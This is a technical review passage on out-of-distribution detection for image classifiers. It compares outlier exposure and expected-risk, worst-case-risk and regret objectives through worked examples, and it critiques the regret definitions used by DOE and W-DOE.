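# Expected risk and worst-case regret as training objectives for out-of-distribution detection

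## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and the objectives used to train for it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine learning model falls outside the kinds of data it was trained on. It matters mostly for classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes and have no built-in "none of these" option. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. A classifier trained on it will assign even a photograph of a tulip to one of those classes, because it outputs ten probabilities that must add up to one. New photographs of the ten classes are in-distribution (ID) inputs for this classifier, and the tulip is an OOD input. A good detector flags the tulip without rejecting too many ID inputs.

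Several neighbouring fields study nearly the same problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces all of them to the failure of the closed-set assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data. Open-set recognition usually holds back some of a dataset's classes during training and tests on them. Novelty detection is the extreme case with a single known class, and anomaly detection allows for some abnormal examples in the training data.

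An input can look unfamiliar without being OOD in the sense used here. A cartoon of a cat looks unlike the training photographs, but "cat" is still the right answer. This is covariate shift, where the inputs look different but their classes stay the same, and the classifier should handle it. The tulip is a semantic shift, because no answer on the list is correct. Some semantic shifts are much harder to spot than others. CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, includes pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 lacks, and a pickup looks much like both an automobile and a truck.

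### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A detector consists of a score $s(x)$, which is meant to be higher for ID inputs, and a threshold $\tau$. If $s(x) \ge \tau$ the system accepts the input as ID, and otherwise flags it. The usual scores come straight from the classifier's output. For $K$ classes the network computes $K$ raw numbers called logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

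$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposes using the largest of these probabilities, $\max_k p_k(x)$, as the score, known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposes using the largest logit, $\max_k f_k(x)$, instead, under the name MaxLogit.

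MSP and MaxLogit can rank inputs differently. Suppose one input has two logits of 10 and eight of 0, while another has one logit of 3 and nine of 0. The first gets an MSP of about 0.50, because two classes split the probability between them, and the second gets about 0.69. The second input therefore has the higher MSP, even though the first has a far higher MaxLogit score. We would expect the first pattern from a familiar object that could be either of two similar breeds of dog, so MaxLogit should help most when there are many similar classes. Measurements are consistent with this. With the 365 scene types of Places365 as ID data, MaxLogit raised the average AUROC (a measure of separation, explained below) from 76.0% to 85.8%, but with CIFAR-10 the increase was only from 90.08% to 90.22%.

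Plain accuracy is a poor yardstick for a detector. If outliers are rare, a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right. Researchers mostly report two other numbers:

- FPR95 fixes the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, then counts the share of OOD inputs that pass too. An FPR95 of 35% means that 35 of every 100 outliers get accepted as familiar. Lower is better.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

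FPR95, unlike AUROC, depends on which class is treated as positive, so FPR95 figures from papers with different conventions are not comparable. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of *ID* inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. Neither metric accounts for how common outliers are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs produces about fifty false alarms for every outlier in the data.

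### Why classifiers are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs

One would hope that a classifier facing a tulip would spread its probability evenly. Usually it doesn't. Softmax is built from exponentials, so modest differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a small classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its top class 91% on average. (Detection still worked reasonably well, with an AUROC of 90%, since real digits tended to get even higher confidence. What counts is the ranking.)

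Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a very mild condition on the weights, the top probability of a network with the common ReLU activation tends to 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost any fixed direction. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. A straight line away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. The theorem does not directly apply to images, because their pixel values are bounded.

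For photographs, a more relevant explanation is probably that ordinary training rewards only features that separate the known classes from one another, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues. Features that separate cats from airplanes may not separate cats from dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. A detector that measured distance in the network's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The same paper distinguishes doubt about which known label is right from doubt about whether any of them is, which MSP does not. An ambiguous photo of a cat can leave a lot of doubt about which label is right but none that one of them is.

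*Post-hoc* methods start from a finished classifier and change only the score. They take little compute, need no outliers, and don't change classification accuracy. But they can use only what the network already computes. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both ID and OOD images, and even it could not cleanly separate the two on the harder datasets. The model's training also affects how well each score works. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of one image network that differed only in their training, and no detector was best on all of them. Averaged over detectors, AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard training recipe and then fell slightly.

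The alternative is to train the model for detection, with or without example outliers.

### Outlier exposure

The best-known way of training with example outliers is outlier exposure (OE), the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. The designer collects *surrogate outliers*, OOD examples that stand in for the unknown ones, and trains the classifier to be right on ID data and maximally unsure on the surrogates. With $D_{\text{ID}}$ for the ID distribution, $D_{\text{s}}$ for the surrogate distribution and $U$ for the uniform distribution, which gives each class probability $1/K$, the objective to minimise is

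$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{ID}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{s}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(x))\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct class $y$ gets a high probability. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's prediction lies from uniform:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k} = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k.$$

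*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) writes the second term as the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction. The original paper uses the cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the constant $\log K$, so training is the same with either form.

With two classes and natural logarithms, if the model assigns an outlier probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is $-\log 2 - \tfrac12(\log 0.99 + \log 0.01) \approx 1.61$. The loss falls to about 0.51 at 0.9 and 0.1, about 0.02 at 0.6 and 0.4, and exactly 0 at 0.5 and 0.5. It is unbounded because it includes the negative logarithm of the smaller probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The gradient with respect to each logit is $p_k - 1/K$, so a training step pushes down the logits of classes with probability above $1/K$ and pushes up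 those of classes below it.

The outlier loss is zero exactly when MSP is at its minimum, $1/K$, so training with this loss suits MSP well. It suits MaxLogit less well, because adding 5 to every logit raises MaxLogit by 5 without changing the loss.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of outliers relative to classification. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, values they chose so that classification accuracy barely fell. For CIFAR-10, they took their surrogate outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images, after removing the CIFAR images. On every task they tried, OE improved average detection of kinds of outlier the classifier had never seen.

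The uniform target is also a choice, and it trains the model to treat a pickup truck as no more like a truck than like a frog. *AOE* (2026) analyses uniform labels as the limit of progressively softened labels and finds, under its assumptions, that this limit contracts the model's outputs more than a well-chosen intermediate softening would. Changing the target, however, leaves the rest of the problem unsolved.

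### The OOD distribution gap

The rest of the problem is that the second term of the objective is an average over the surrogate outliers, $D_{\text{s}}$, which differ from the outliers the model will meet in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) calls this difference the OOD distribution gap. A model can get the second term close to zero and still be confident about tulips if the surrogates included nothing like a tulip.

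The gap's effect on detection depends on what the model learns from the surrogates. In the original OE experiments, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as surrogates also learned to flag emojis, which look very different from photographs. But when the same researchers used noise-distorted images as surrogates, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Li and colleagues found a related result for post-hoc scores. When they selected the feature directions most useful for detecting one OOD dataset, detection of that dataset improved but detection of two others got worse. They did not retrain a model, so this is only indirect evidence about OE, but it suggests that the cues for detecting one kind of outlier can be wrong for another.

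Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure the gap between surrogate and real outliers as a Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one would have to move the surrogates to turn them into the real outliers. They prove a guarantee that weakens as this distance grows. A weaker guarantee does not necessarily mean a worse detector, but *RODEO* (2025) shows that in a simple Gaussian setting the error does rise to 50%, the same as guessing, once the real outliers are far enough from the surrogates.

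One response is to find better surrogates, and the other is to train on the available ones with an objective other than minimizing average loss.

### Expected risk, worst-case risk and regret

Let $h$ be a model, $D$ a distribution of inputs and $\ell$ a loss, which for outliers is the KL term above. The *expected risk* of $h$ on $D$ is its average loss there:

$$R_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(h(x))\big].$$

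OE minimises this risk for $D = D_{\text{s}}$, alongside the ID loss. The designer has to supply one distribution, in practice one dataset. The average risk can be low even when the model fails on every outlier of a rare kind. If one surrogate outlier in a hundred is a tulip, and a two-class model assigns probability 0.99 to one class on every tulip, the tulips add only about 0.016 to the risk.

The *worst-case risk* replaces the single distribution with a set $\mathcal{D}$ and takes the largest expected risk in it:

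$$\sup_{D\in\mathcal{D}} R_D(h).$$

Minimising the worst-case expected risk over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of outlier distributions is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The designer must choose $\mathcal{D}$, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only reweightings of the surrogates, training can give more weight to the tulips already present but cannot cover a kind of input that the surrogates lack. A Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a certain average distance of the surrogates, does include new kinds of input, but it can also include distributions that overlap with the ID data. The "worst outliers" may then be ordinary cats, and training will penalise the classifier for recognising them.

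Worst-case risk has a known weakness. Some distributions are harder than others for every model, and the hardest one can dominate the maximum even if no model could do better on it. The *regret* of $h$ on $D$ corrects for this by subtracting the lowest risk that any model in a comparison class $\mathcal{H}$ can reach on the same distribution:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_D(h) = R_D(h) - \inf_{h'\in\mathcal{H}} R_D(h').$$

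A model with a risk of 0.30 on a distribution where the best allowed model gets 0.25 has a regret of 0.05. The *worst-case regret* is then

$$\sup_{D\in\mathcal{D}} \Big[ R_D(h) - \inf_{h'\in\mathcal{H}} R_D(h') \Big].$$

In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) proposed minimising worst-case regret as an alternative to DRO. They considered distribution shift in general rather than outliers in particular. Wang, Ye and colleagues applied the idea to OOD detection, taking the worst case over a set of outlier distributions and calling it "worst OOD regret" (WOR).

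Regret requires the most information from the designer, who has to supply the set $\mathcal{D}$ and the comparison class $\mathcal{H}$, then find the best achievable risk on each distribution, which is usually unknown. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* ("excess risk" is another name for regret), estimate these risks by training a separate model for each distribution in the set alongside the main one. This is feasible when the set covers a handful of hospitals with different patients, but not when it has to cover every conceivable kind of outlier.

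Some choices of the comparison class $\mathcal{H}$ also make worst-case regret equal to worst-case risk. A model that ignores its input and always gives each class probability $1/K$ is useless as a classifier, but its KL loss is zero on every outlier distribution. An ordinary network becomes this model when its last layer is all zeros. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains this model, the subtracted term is always zero. The two objectives can differ only if $\mathcal{H}$ excludes it, for instance by requiring the comparison models to classify ID data well too.

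All of these objectives can use the same ID term, since the ID data are supposed to be the same in training and in use. They differ in what they require of the model on outliers. None of them measures detection directly. FPR95 and AUROC depend on how much ID and OOD scores overlap, and a model that becomes less confident about outliers such as tulips can also become less confident about ID inputs such as cats. The best objective is therefore the one that, given only surrogates to train on, best separates ID inputs from outliers that were not in training.

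## When average risk, worst-case risk and regret choose different detectors

The three objectives can disagree even when the detector has only one number to adjust. Suppose that each input is a single number $x$ and that ID inputs follow $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outliers come in two kinds. Near outliers follow $N(1,1)$ and overlap heavily with the ID inputs, while far outliers follow $N(4,1)$ and hardly overlap with them. The detector flags every $x$ above a threshold $t$. Its error on outliers with mean $\mu$ is the share of ID inputs it flags plus the share of outliers it misses:

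$$E_\mu(t) = \Phi(-t) + \Phi(t-\mu),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from $N(0,1)$ falls below $z$. Flagging everything gives an error of 1, and so does flagging nothing.

If there were only one kind of outlier, the best threshold would be the midpoint $\mu/2$, where the two bell curves cross, and the lowest possible error would be $2\Phi(-\mu/2)$. This is 0.617 for near outliers (at $t=0.5$) and 0.046 for far ones (at $t=2$). No rule for judging a single $x$ can achieve a lower error, so most of the error on near outliers is unavoidable.

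### One threshold for near and far outliers

Now the designer has to pick one threshold for both kinds, and 90% of the surrogates happen to be far outliers. Expected risk gives the near error a weight of 0.1 and the far error a weight of 0.9. Setting the derivative of the weighted error to zero gives

$$0.1\,e^{t-1/2} + 0.9\,e^{4t-8} = 1,$$

which has the solution $t \approx 1.90$. This threshold is almost ideal for far outliers, but it misses 82% of the near ones.

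Under worst-case risk, by contrast, the far outliers don't affect the choice of threshold, because the detector misses more near outliers than far ones at every threshold. Worst-case risk is lowest at $t = 0.50$, which flags 31% of ID inputs.

Worst-case regret subtracts 0.617 from the near error and 0.046 from the far error before comparing them. As the threshold rises from 0.5 to 2, regret increases on near outliers and decreases on far ones. The larger of the two regrets is therefore smallest where they are equal, at $t \approx 1.19$. At this threshold, the detector flags 12% of ID inputs and misses 57% of near outliers and 0.2% of far ones.

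| Objective | Threshold | Near error | Far error | Near regret | Far regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk, 90% far | 1.90 | 0.844 | 0.047 | 0.227 | 0.001 |
| Worst-case risk | 0.50 | 0.617 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.263 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.19 | 0.692 | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Expected risk, 50% far | 1.17 | 0.689 | 0.122 | 0.072 | 0.077 |

(The regrets come from unrounded errors, so some differ from the table's own subtractions in the last digit.)

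Which threshold is preferable depends on the mix of near and far outliers in use. If 90% are far, like the surrogates, the expected-risk threshold has the lowest average error by construction, at 0.126, compared with 0.177 for the regret threshold and 0.340 for the worst-case-risk threshold. If 90% are near, the average errors are 0.764 for expected risk, 0.635 for regret and 0.586 for worst-case risk. The regret threshold comes second both times, about 0.05 behind the best. Roughly, it accepts a moderate loss under any mix to avoid a large loss under an unfavorable one.

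In the last row of the table, expected risk gives nearly the same threshold as the regret objective because the surrogates contain equal numbers of near and far outliers. A designer who can collect a balanced set of surrogates may therefore have little to gain from a different objective.

### Outliers that come arbitrarily close to the ID data

The nearest outliers in this example have mean 1, but the definition of an outlier doesn't guarantee such a margin. Suppose the set contains every $N(\mu,1)$ with $\mu$ at least some minimum $m$. The error falls as $\mu$ grows, so the worst case is $\mu = m$, and minimizing worst-case risk gives $t = m/2$. With $m = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.05, and the detector flags 48% of ID inputs while its error on the nearest outliers is still 0.960.

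As $m$ shrinks to zero, the worst-case risk of every threshold $t$ approaches $\Phi(-t) + \Phi(t) = 1$, so in the limit the designer cannot use worst-case risk to choose between thresholds.

Regret avoids this problem because the best achievable error on outliers with a tiny $\mu$ is also close to 1, so no threshold has much regret on them. For a given $t$, regret peaks at $\mu = 2t/3$, drops to zero at $\mu = 2t$, and then rises towards $\Phi(-t)$ as the outliers move far away. Worst-case regret is smallest when the peak equals this limit, which happens when $\Phi(t/3) = 2/3$. This gives $t \approx 1.29$ and a worst-case regret of 0.098. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore gives a reasonable detector even when the outliers may have any positive mean.

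### The general argument, and a case where it fails

Agarwal and Zhang use the term minimax regret optimisation (MRO) for minimising worst-case regret. They show that minimising worst-case risk instead tends to focus on the noisiest distribution in the set, even if no model can reduce the noise.

Their proof uses an even smaller example than the two Gaussians. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1. The estimate must be either 0.3 or 0.6 for both distributions, and the loss is its squared distance to the value produced. An estimate of 0.3 has a risk of 0.04 on the constant and 0.29 on the coin, while 0.6 has a risk of 0.25 on the constant and 0.26 on the coin. Minimizing worst-case risk selects 0.6, because 0.26 is less than 0.29. But 0.25 of each estimate's risk on the coin is noise. Regret subtracts the lower of the two risks on each distribution,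 so the largest regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore selects 0.3, which is also closer on the whole to the true means of 0.1 and 0.5.

Both rules are older than machine learning. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of decisions around minimising the largest expected loss. Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's work in 1951 and proposed first subtracting from each loss the smallest loss possible in the same state of the world. Researchers also built classifiers based on regret before they applied regret to outliers. Zhang and colleagues cite a "minimax regret classifier" that Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro published in 2007 for problems where the class proportions are uncertain.

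Regret does not always choose better, though, and Agarwal and Zhang give a counterexample themselves. It involves three models and two distributions. With 0.01 in place of their arbitrarily small number, the risks and regrets are:

| Model | Risk on first distribution | Risk on second distribution | Regret on first | Regret on second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
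| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 |

Worst-case regret picks B, by a margin of 0.01, and worst-case risk picks C. Most people would want C, because its risk is only 0.01 higher than B's on the first distribution and 0.50 lower on the second. Regret favors B because of model A. Neither objective picks A, but its perfect result on the first distribution gives B and C large, nearly equal regrets there. Without A, regret picks C, whose largest regret is 0.01, compared with 0.50 for B. The choice between two models can therefore depend on a third that nobody would use, so the comparison class matters a great deal when regret is applied to outliers.

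### Finding the right mixture

Agarwal and Zhang prove that, for a finite set of distributions, ordinary expected-risk training on some mixture of them gives the minimax-regret solution. In the two-Gaussian example that mixture is 49.3% near and 50.7% far, which is why a balanced mix of surrogates nearly reproduced the regret threshold. Worst-case risk also corresponds to a mixture, which is 100% near. All three objectives are therefore averages over near and far outliers, and they differ in how the weights are set. With expected risk, the weights come from whatever outliers the designer happened to collect.

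Their algorithm finds the weights by alternating between two steps:

1. Train the best model for the current mixture of distributions.
2. Multiply the weight of each distribution by an exponential function of the model's regret on it, rescale the weights to add up to one, and repeat.

Started from equal weights, the first round on the two Gaussians gives the threshold 1.17, with regrets of 0.072 and 0.077. The far outliers have slightly more regret, so their weight goes up a little, towards 50.7%. If the second step used risk instead, it would compare errors of 0.689 and 0.122 and keep shifting weight to the near outliers until nothing else was left. (The formal guarantee applies to the average over all rounds rather than to the last model.)

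The computation grows in proportion to the number of distributions, so the method suits small to moderate sets. Agarwal and Zhang also describe a scaled version that divides each regret by a factor that reflects how hard its distribution is to estimate from the available sample. Without this scaling, a distribution that depends on heavily reweighting a few examples can weaken the guarantee for all the others.

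### Regret measured on outliers alone

OOD detection has no such list of distributions, so methods that use regret there have to search for the worst one. Wang and colleagues introduced the first such method, distributional-agnostic outlier exposure (DOE), in 2023. They preferred regret to risk because regret accounts for how well the model can fit an extremely large space of unseen data. Wang, Han and colleagues extended DOE in 2025 with *W-DOE*, which limits the search to a Wasserstein ball around the surrogates. They favor regret because some outliers have a high loss that the model cannot reduce, and regret should direct training to the outliers on which it can still improve.

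This is the argument about irreducible loss again, and it would be a good one if the subtracted term were larger for some outlier distributions than for others. With the definition that both methods use, it isn't. (Neither paper makes this objection. It is an independent analysis of their definitions, as are the repair below and the calculations about the gradient estimate.)

The definition subtracts the lowest outlier loss that any setting of the network's weights can reach, regardless of how that network treats ID data. The comparison class therefore includes the uniform predictor described earlier, the network with an all-zero last layer. Its outlier loss is zero, so the subtracted term is always zero and worst OOD regret, as defined, equals worst-case OOD risk. Using cross-entropy in place of the KL divergence would only change the subtracted constant from 0 to $\log K$. Limiting the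 size of the weights wouldn't separate regret from risk either, because zeros satisfy any such limit.

DOE's practical objective has the same property. To imitate new outliers, DOE adds a perturbation $\alpha P$ to the network's weights $W$ while processing the surrogates, and searches for the $P$ that maximizes the regret. The subtracted term is the lowest loss over all weights $W'$ with the same perturbation added. But $W'$ can cancel the perturbation in the last layer, so the minimum is again zero for every $P$.

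In their 2025 work, Wang and colleagues call the best achievable risk on real outliers "typically a negligible constant" for large models, and in a one-dimensional simulation they treat it as close to zero because the ID and outlier data are separable. Both statements seem right, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that limited fitting power makes regret the better objective, which holds only if the best achievable risk is substantial on some distributions.

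A small change to the definition restores the argument, namely requiring the comparison model to classify ID data well too. One way is to compute regret on the whole training objective,

$$J_D(h) = R_{\text{ID}}(h) + \lambda R_D(h),$$

where $R_{\text{ID}}$ is the classification loss, and to subtract $\inf_{h'} J_D(h')$. The two-Gaussian example already worked like this, because its error included ID false alarms. Flagging everything would catch all the near outliers, but it could not serve as a benchmark of zero.

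Two outlier distributions show the difference for a classifier with two classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ as in OE for images, and ID inputs with unambiguous labels. In the first, outliers are easy to tell from ID inputs, so a network can give the correct class probability 1 on every ID input and predict the uniform distribution on every outlier. The best $J$ is then zero. In the second, outliers are indistinguishable from ID inputs, so any network must treat both the same way. The best $J$ is then 0.329, reached by giving the correct class a probability of $(1+\lambda/2)/(1+\lambda) \approx 0.833$.

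Now take a model that gives the correct class 0.99 on ID inputs, and so does the same on the lookalikes. Its ID loss is 0.010 and its outlier loss on the lookalikes is 1.614. On the distinguishable outliers, suppose it does a little better, with an outlier loss of 1.325. Then:

| Outlier distribution | Outlier loss | Joint risk $J$ | Best possible $J$ | Joint regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes of ID inputs | 1.614 | 0.817 | 0.329 | 0.488 |
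| Distinguishable outliers | 1.325 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |

Minimising worst-case risk trains the detector on the lookalikes, and so does minimising regret measured on outliers alone. Minimising joint regret trains it on the distinguishable outliers, where training can reduce the loss more. Wang and colleagues wanted regret to have this effect, but joint regret requires an estimate of the best joint loss for every candidate distribution, which neither DOE nor W-DOE computes.

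### What the gradient-norm estimate measures

In practice, both methods estimate regret from a gradient. They multiply all the logits by $\sigma$, differentiate the outlier loss with respect to $\sigma$ at $\sigma = 1$, and square the result. The intuition is that if the loss changes steeply with the scale of the logits, the model must be far from its optimum, so its regret should be large. Wang and colleagues take this technique from invariant risk minimisation, a way of training one predictor for several environments.

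For the KL loss one can work out exactly what this derivative is. With logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$ and plain mean $\bar f$, the loss after scaling is

$$L(\sigma) = \log\sum_j e^{\sigma f_j} - \sigma \bar f - \log K,$$

and its derivative at $\sigma = 1$ is

$$L'(1) = \sum_k p_k f_k - \bar f.$$

This is the mean logit weighted by the model's own predictions, minus the plain mean logit. It is zero when all the logits are equal and grows as the model puts more probability on a few high logits. For two classes everything depends on the gap between the two logits:

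| Logit gap | Top probability | Loss | Derivative | Estimate (derivative squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.120 | 0.231 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.434 | 0.762 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.325 | 1.928 | 3.717 |

With two classes, the estimate always ranks individual outliers in the same order as the loss, since both increase with the size of the gap. With more classes, the rankings can differ in places, but a large loss still always comes with a large derivative. This is because $L(\sigma)$ is convex and equals zero at $\sigma = 0$, which implies $L'(1) \ge L(1)$. The derivative can therefore be zero only when the loss is zero.

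This makes sense because setting $\sigma = 0$ makes every logit zero and the prediction uniform, which minimises the outlier loss for any model. The derivative therefore measures how far the model is from the uniform predictor, the same predictor that made the subtracted term vanish. The derivative is more informative for a classification loss, because a model that makes some mistakes usually has a best scale above zero.

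More importantly, the estimate contains no ID data. A lookalike of an ID cat on which the classifier is rightly confident gets a high value, and so does a badly misjudged tulip. The estimate therefore does not distinguish avoidable losses from unavoidable ones, although making that distinction was the reason for using regret.

Squaring does give the most confident mistakes more weight in the search for a perturbation that raises the estimate, because going from a gap of 2 to a gap of 4 multiplies the loss by about 3 but the estimate by about 6.4. This might be useful in itself, and it could explain why DOE detected outliers better with this estimate than with plain risk in the DOE paper's CIFAR-100 comparison (an FPR95 of 25.74% against 30.33%). However, squaring affects only the search, since DOE and W-DOE update the model on the ordinary outlier loss once they have found a perturbation.

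The 2023 and 2025 estimates also differ from each other. Let $d_i$ be the derivative for the $i$-th of $n$ surrogates in a batch. DOE squares the mean, and W-DOE averages the squares:

$$\text{DOE: } \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i\Big)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{W-DOE: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2 .$$

W-DOE's estimate is never smaller than DOE's, and the difference is the variance of the $d_i$. Suppose one surrogate in a batch of two has a logit gap of 4 and the other has no gap. Their mean derivative is 0.964, so DOE's estimate is 0.929, but W-DOE's is 1.859. In a second batch, both surrogates have a derivative of 0.964, and both estimates are 0.929. DOE therefore ranks the two batches equally, while W-DOE ranks the one with a single very confident mistake higher.

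Wang and colleagues switched to the mean of squares for a mathematical reason. A duality theorem turns the search over a Wasserstein ball into a separate search for each input, with a penalty for moving it too far, but the theorem requires a quantity that is an average over single inputs. The square of a mean is not one. (To save computation, W-DOE then goes back to one perturbation for the whole batch, and measures the distance moved in the network's internal features.)

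### Regret as a score for a single input

Regret can also serve as a detection score, computed on a trained classifier without any outliers. Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare a learner with a "genie", a hypothetical learner that is given the correct label of the test input. The genie is restricted to the same model class and uses the model that best fits the training data and the labelled test input together. Regret is the learner's log loss minus the genie's. The worst case is taken over the possible labels of one input rather than over distributions.

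The predictor that minimises this worst-case regret is predictive normalised maximum likelihood (pNML). To compute it:

1. Pick a label $y$, and add the test input $x$ to the training set with that label.
2. Refit the model, and record the probability that it now gives to $y$.
3. Repeat for all $K$ labels, and divide each recorded probability by their sum.

The regret is the logarithm of that sum:

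$$\Gamma(x) = \log \sum_{y=1}^{K} p_{\hat\theta(x,y)}(y \mid x),$$

where $\hat\theta(x,y)$ denotes the parameters after refitting with $x$ labelled as $y$. If one extra example hardly changes the model, the recorded probabilities add up to about 1 and the regret is near zero. If the model will accept any label for $x$ after seeing it once, each probability is close to 1 and the regret approaches $\log K$, about 2.30 for ten classes. The regret of pNML is the same for every label. Any other prediction would have to give some label less probability, which would raise the regret for that label. The two regrets of 0.075 in the Gaussian example are equal for a similar reason.

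Refitting a deep network $K$ times for each test input would be far too slow. Bibas and colleagues therefore treat the network as a fixed feature extractor and derive a formula for its last layer alone:

$$\Gamma(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_i^{\,a}(1-p_i)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the original probability of class $i$, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the features of $x$. The value of $a$ is small when these features point in directions where the training features vary a lot, and close to 1 when they point in directions the training data hardly cover.

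For example, suppose a two-class model predicts class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for each of two inputs. MSP gives both inputs a score of 0.9. But if $a = 0.1$ for the familiar input and $a = 0.9$ for the unfamiliar one, their regrets are 0.023 and 0.320.

Bibas and colleagues tested the score on 74 detection benchmarks, using three network architectures trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and a 30-class subset of ImageNet. They report that it outperformed recent leading methods on nearly all of the benchmarks, by up to 15.6%. That maximum is a poor guide to the typical gain.

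The method can miss out-of-distribution inputs when the model gives one class a probability close to 1, because regret is then low even if there were no training data nearby. The paper acknowledges this limitation and demonstrates it on a small dataset of iris flowers, where regret stays low in empty regions far from the decision boundary. This could matter for extreme inputs, since a ReLU network tends to be most confident very far from its training data.

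### The largest loss among a finite number of inputs

In *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vasiliuk (2025) proposes the expected *maximum* risk over a limited number of inputs, a middle way between average and worst-case risk that does not involve regret. He argues that an average hides rare failures with serious consequences, and that even one such failure can destroy trust in a model.

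The expected maximum loss grows with the number of inputs. If one input in a thousand is an outlier that the detector misses, with a loss of 1, and every other input has a loss of 0, the average loss is 0.001. Over $n$ independent inputs, the expected maximum is the probability of at least one missed outlier, $1 - 0.999^n$. That is about 0.10 for a hundred inputs, 0.63 for a thousand and 0.99995 for ten thousand. The expected maximum equals the average when $n = 1$ and approaches the largest possible loss as $n$ grows. A tool that a clinic uses a hundred times and a filter that processes millions of images could therefore need different detectors, even with the same model and the same rate of outliers.

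Vasiliuk uses the measure to determine when OOD detection is essential and when further effort on it is redundant. On popular computer vision benchmarks, he finds that errors on ID inputs often dominate the overall risk, in which case improving classification would help more than improving OOD detection.

Expected maximum risk accounts for how often outliers occur and how many inputs the system handles. It does not address the OOD distribution gap, because it still needs a distribution to draw outliers from, and surrogates may represent that distribution badly. Unlike regret, it also does not subtract the best achievable risk. As $n$ grows, a few inputs that no model could handle will therefore eventually determine the maximum, which is the same weakness that worst-case risk has.

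## What can be proved about outliers that were never seen in training

Suppose first that the designer has no surrogate outliers, only ID data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a conference paper of 2022, ask when any algorithm could succeed in this situation. They add one label, "outlier", to the $K$ ID classes and let an unknown share of the inputs in use be outliers. Each combination of ID data, outliers and outlier share is a distribution $D$. They call OOD detection *learnable* over a set of such distributions if some algorithm, given only $n$ ID examples, produces a model $h_n$ with

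$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R_D(h_n) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n) \quad\text{for every } D \text{ in the set},$$

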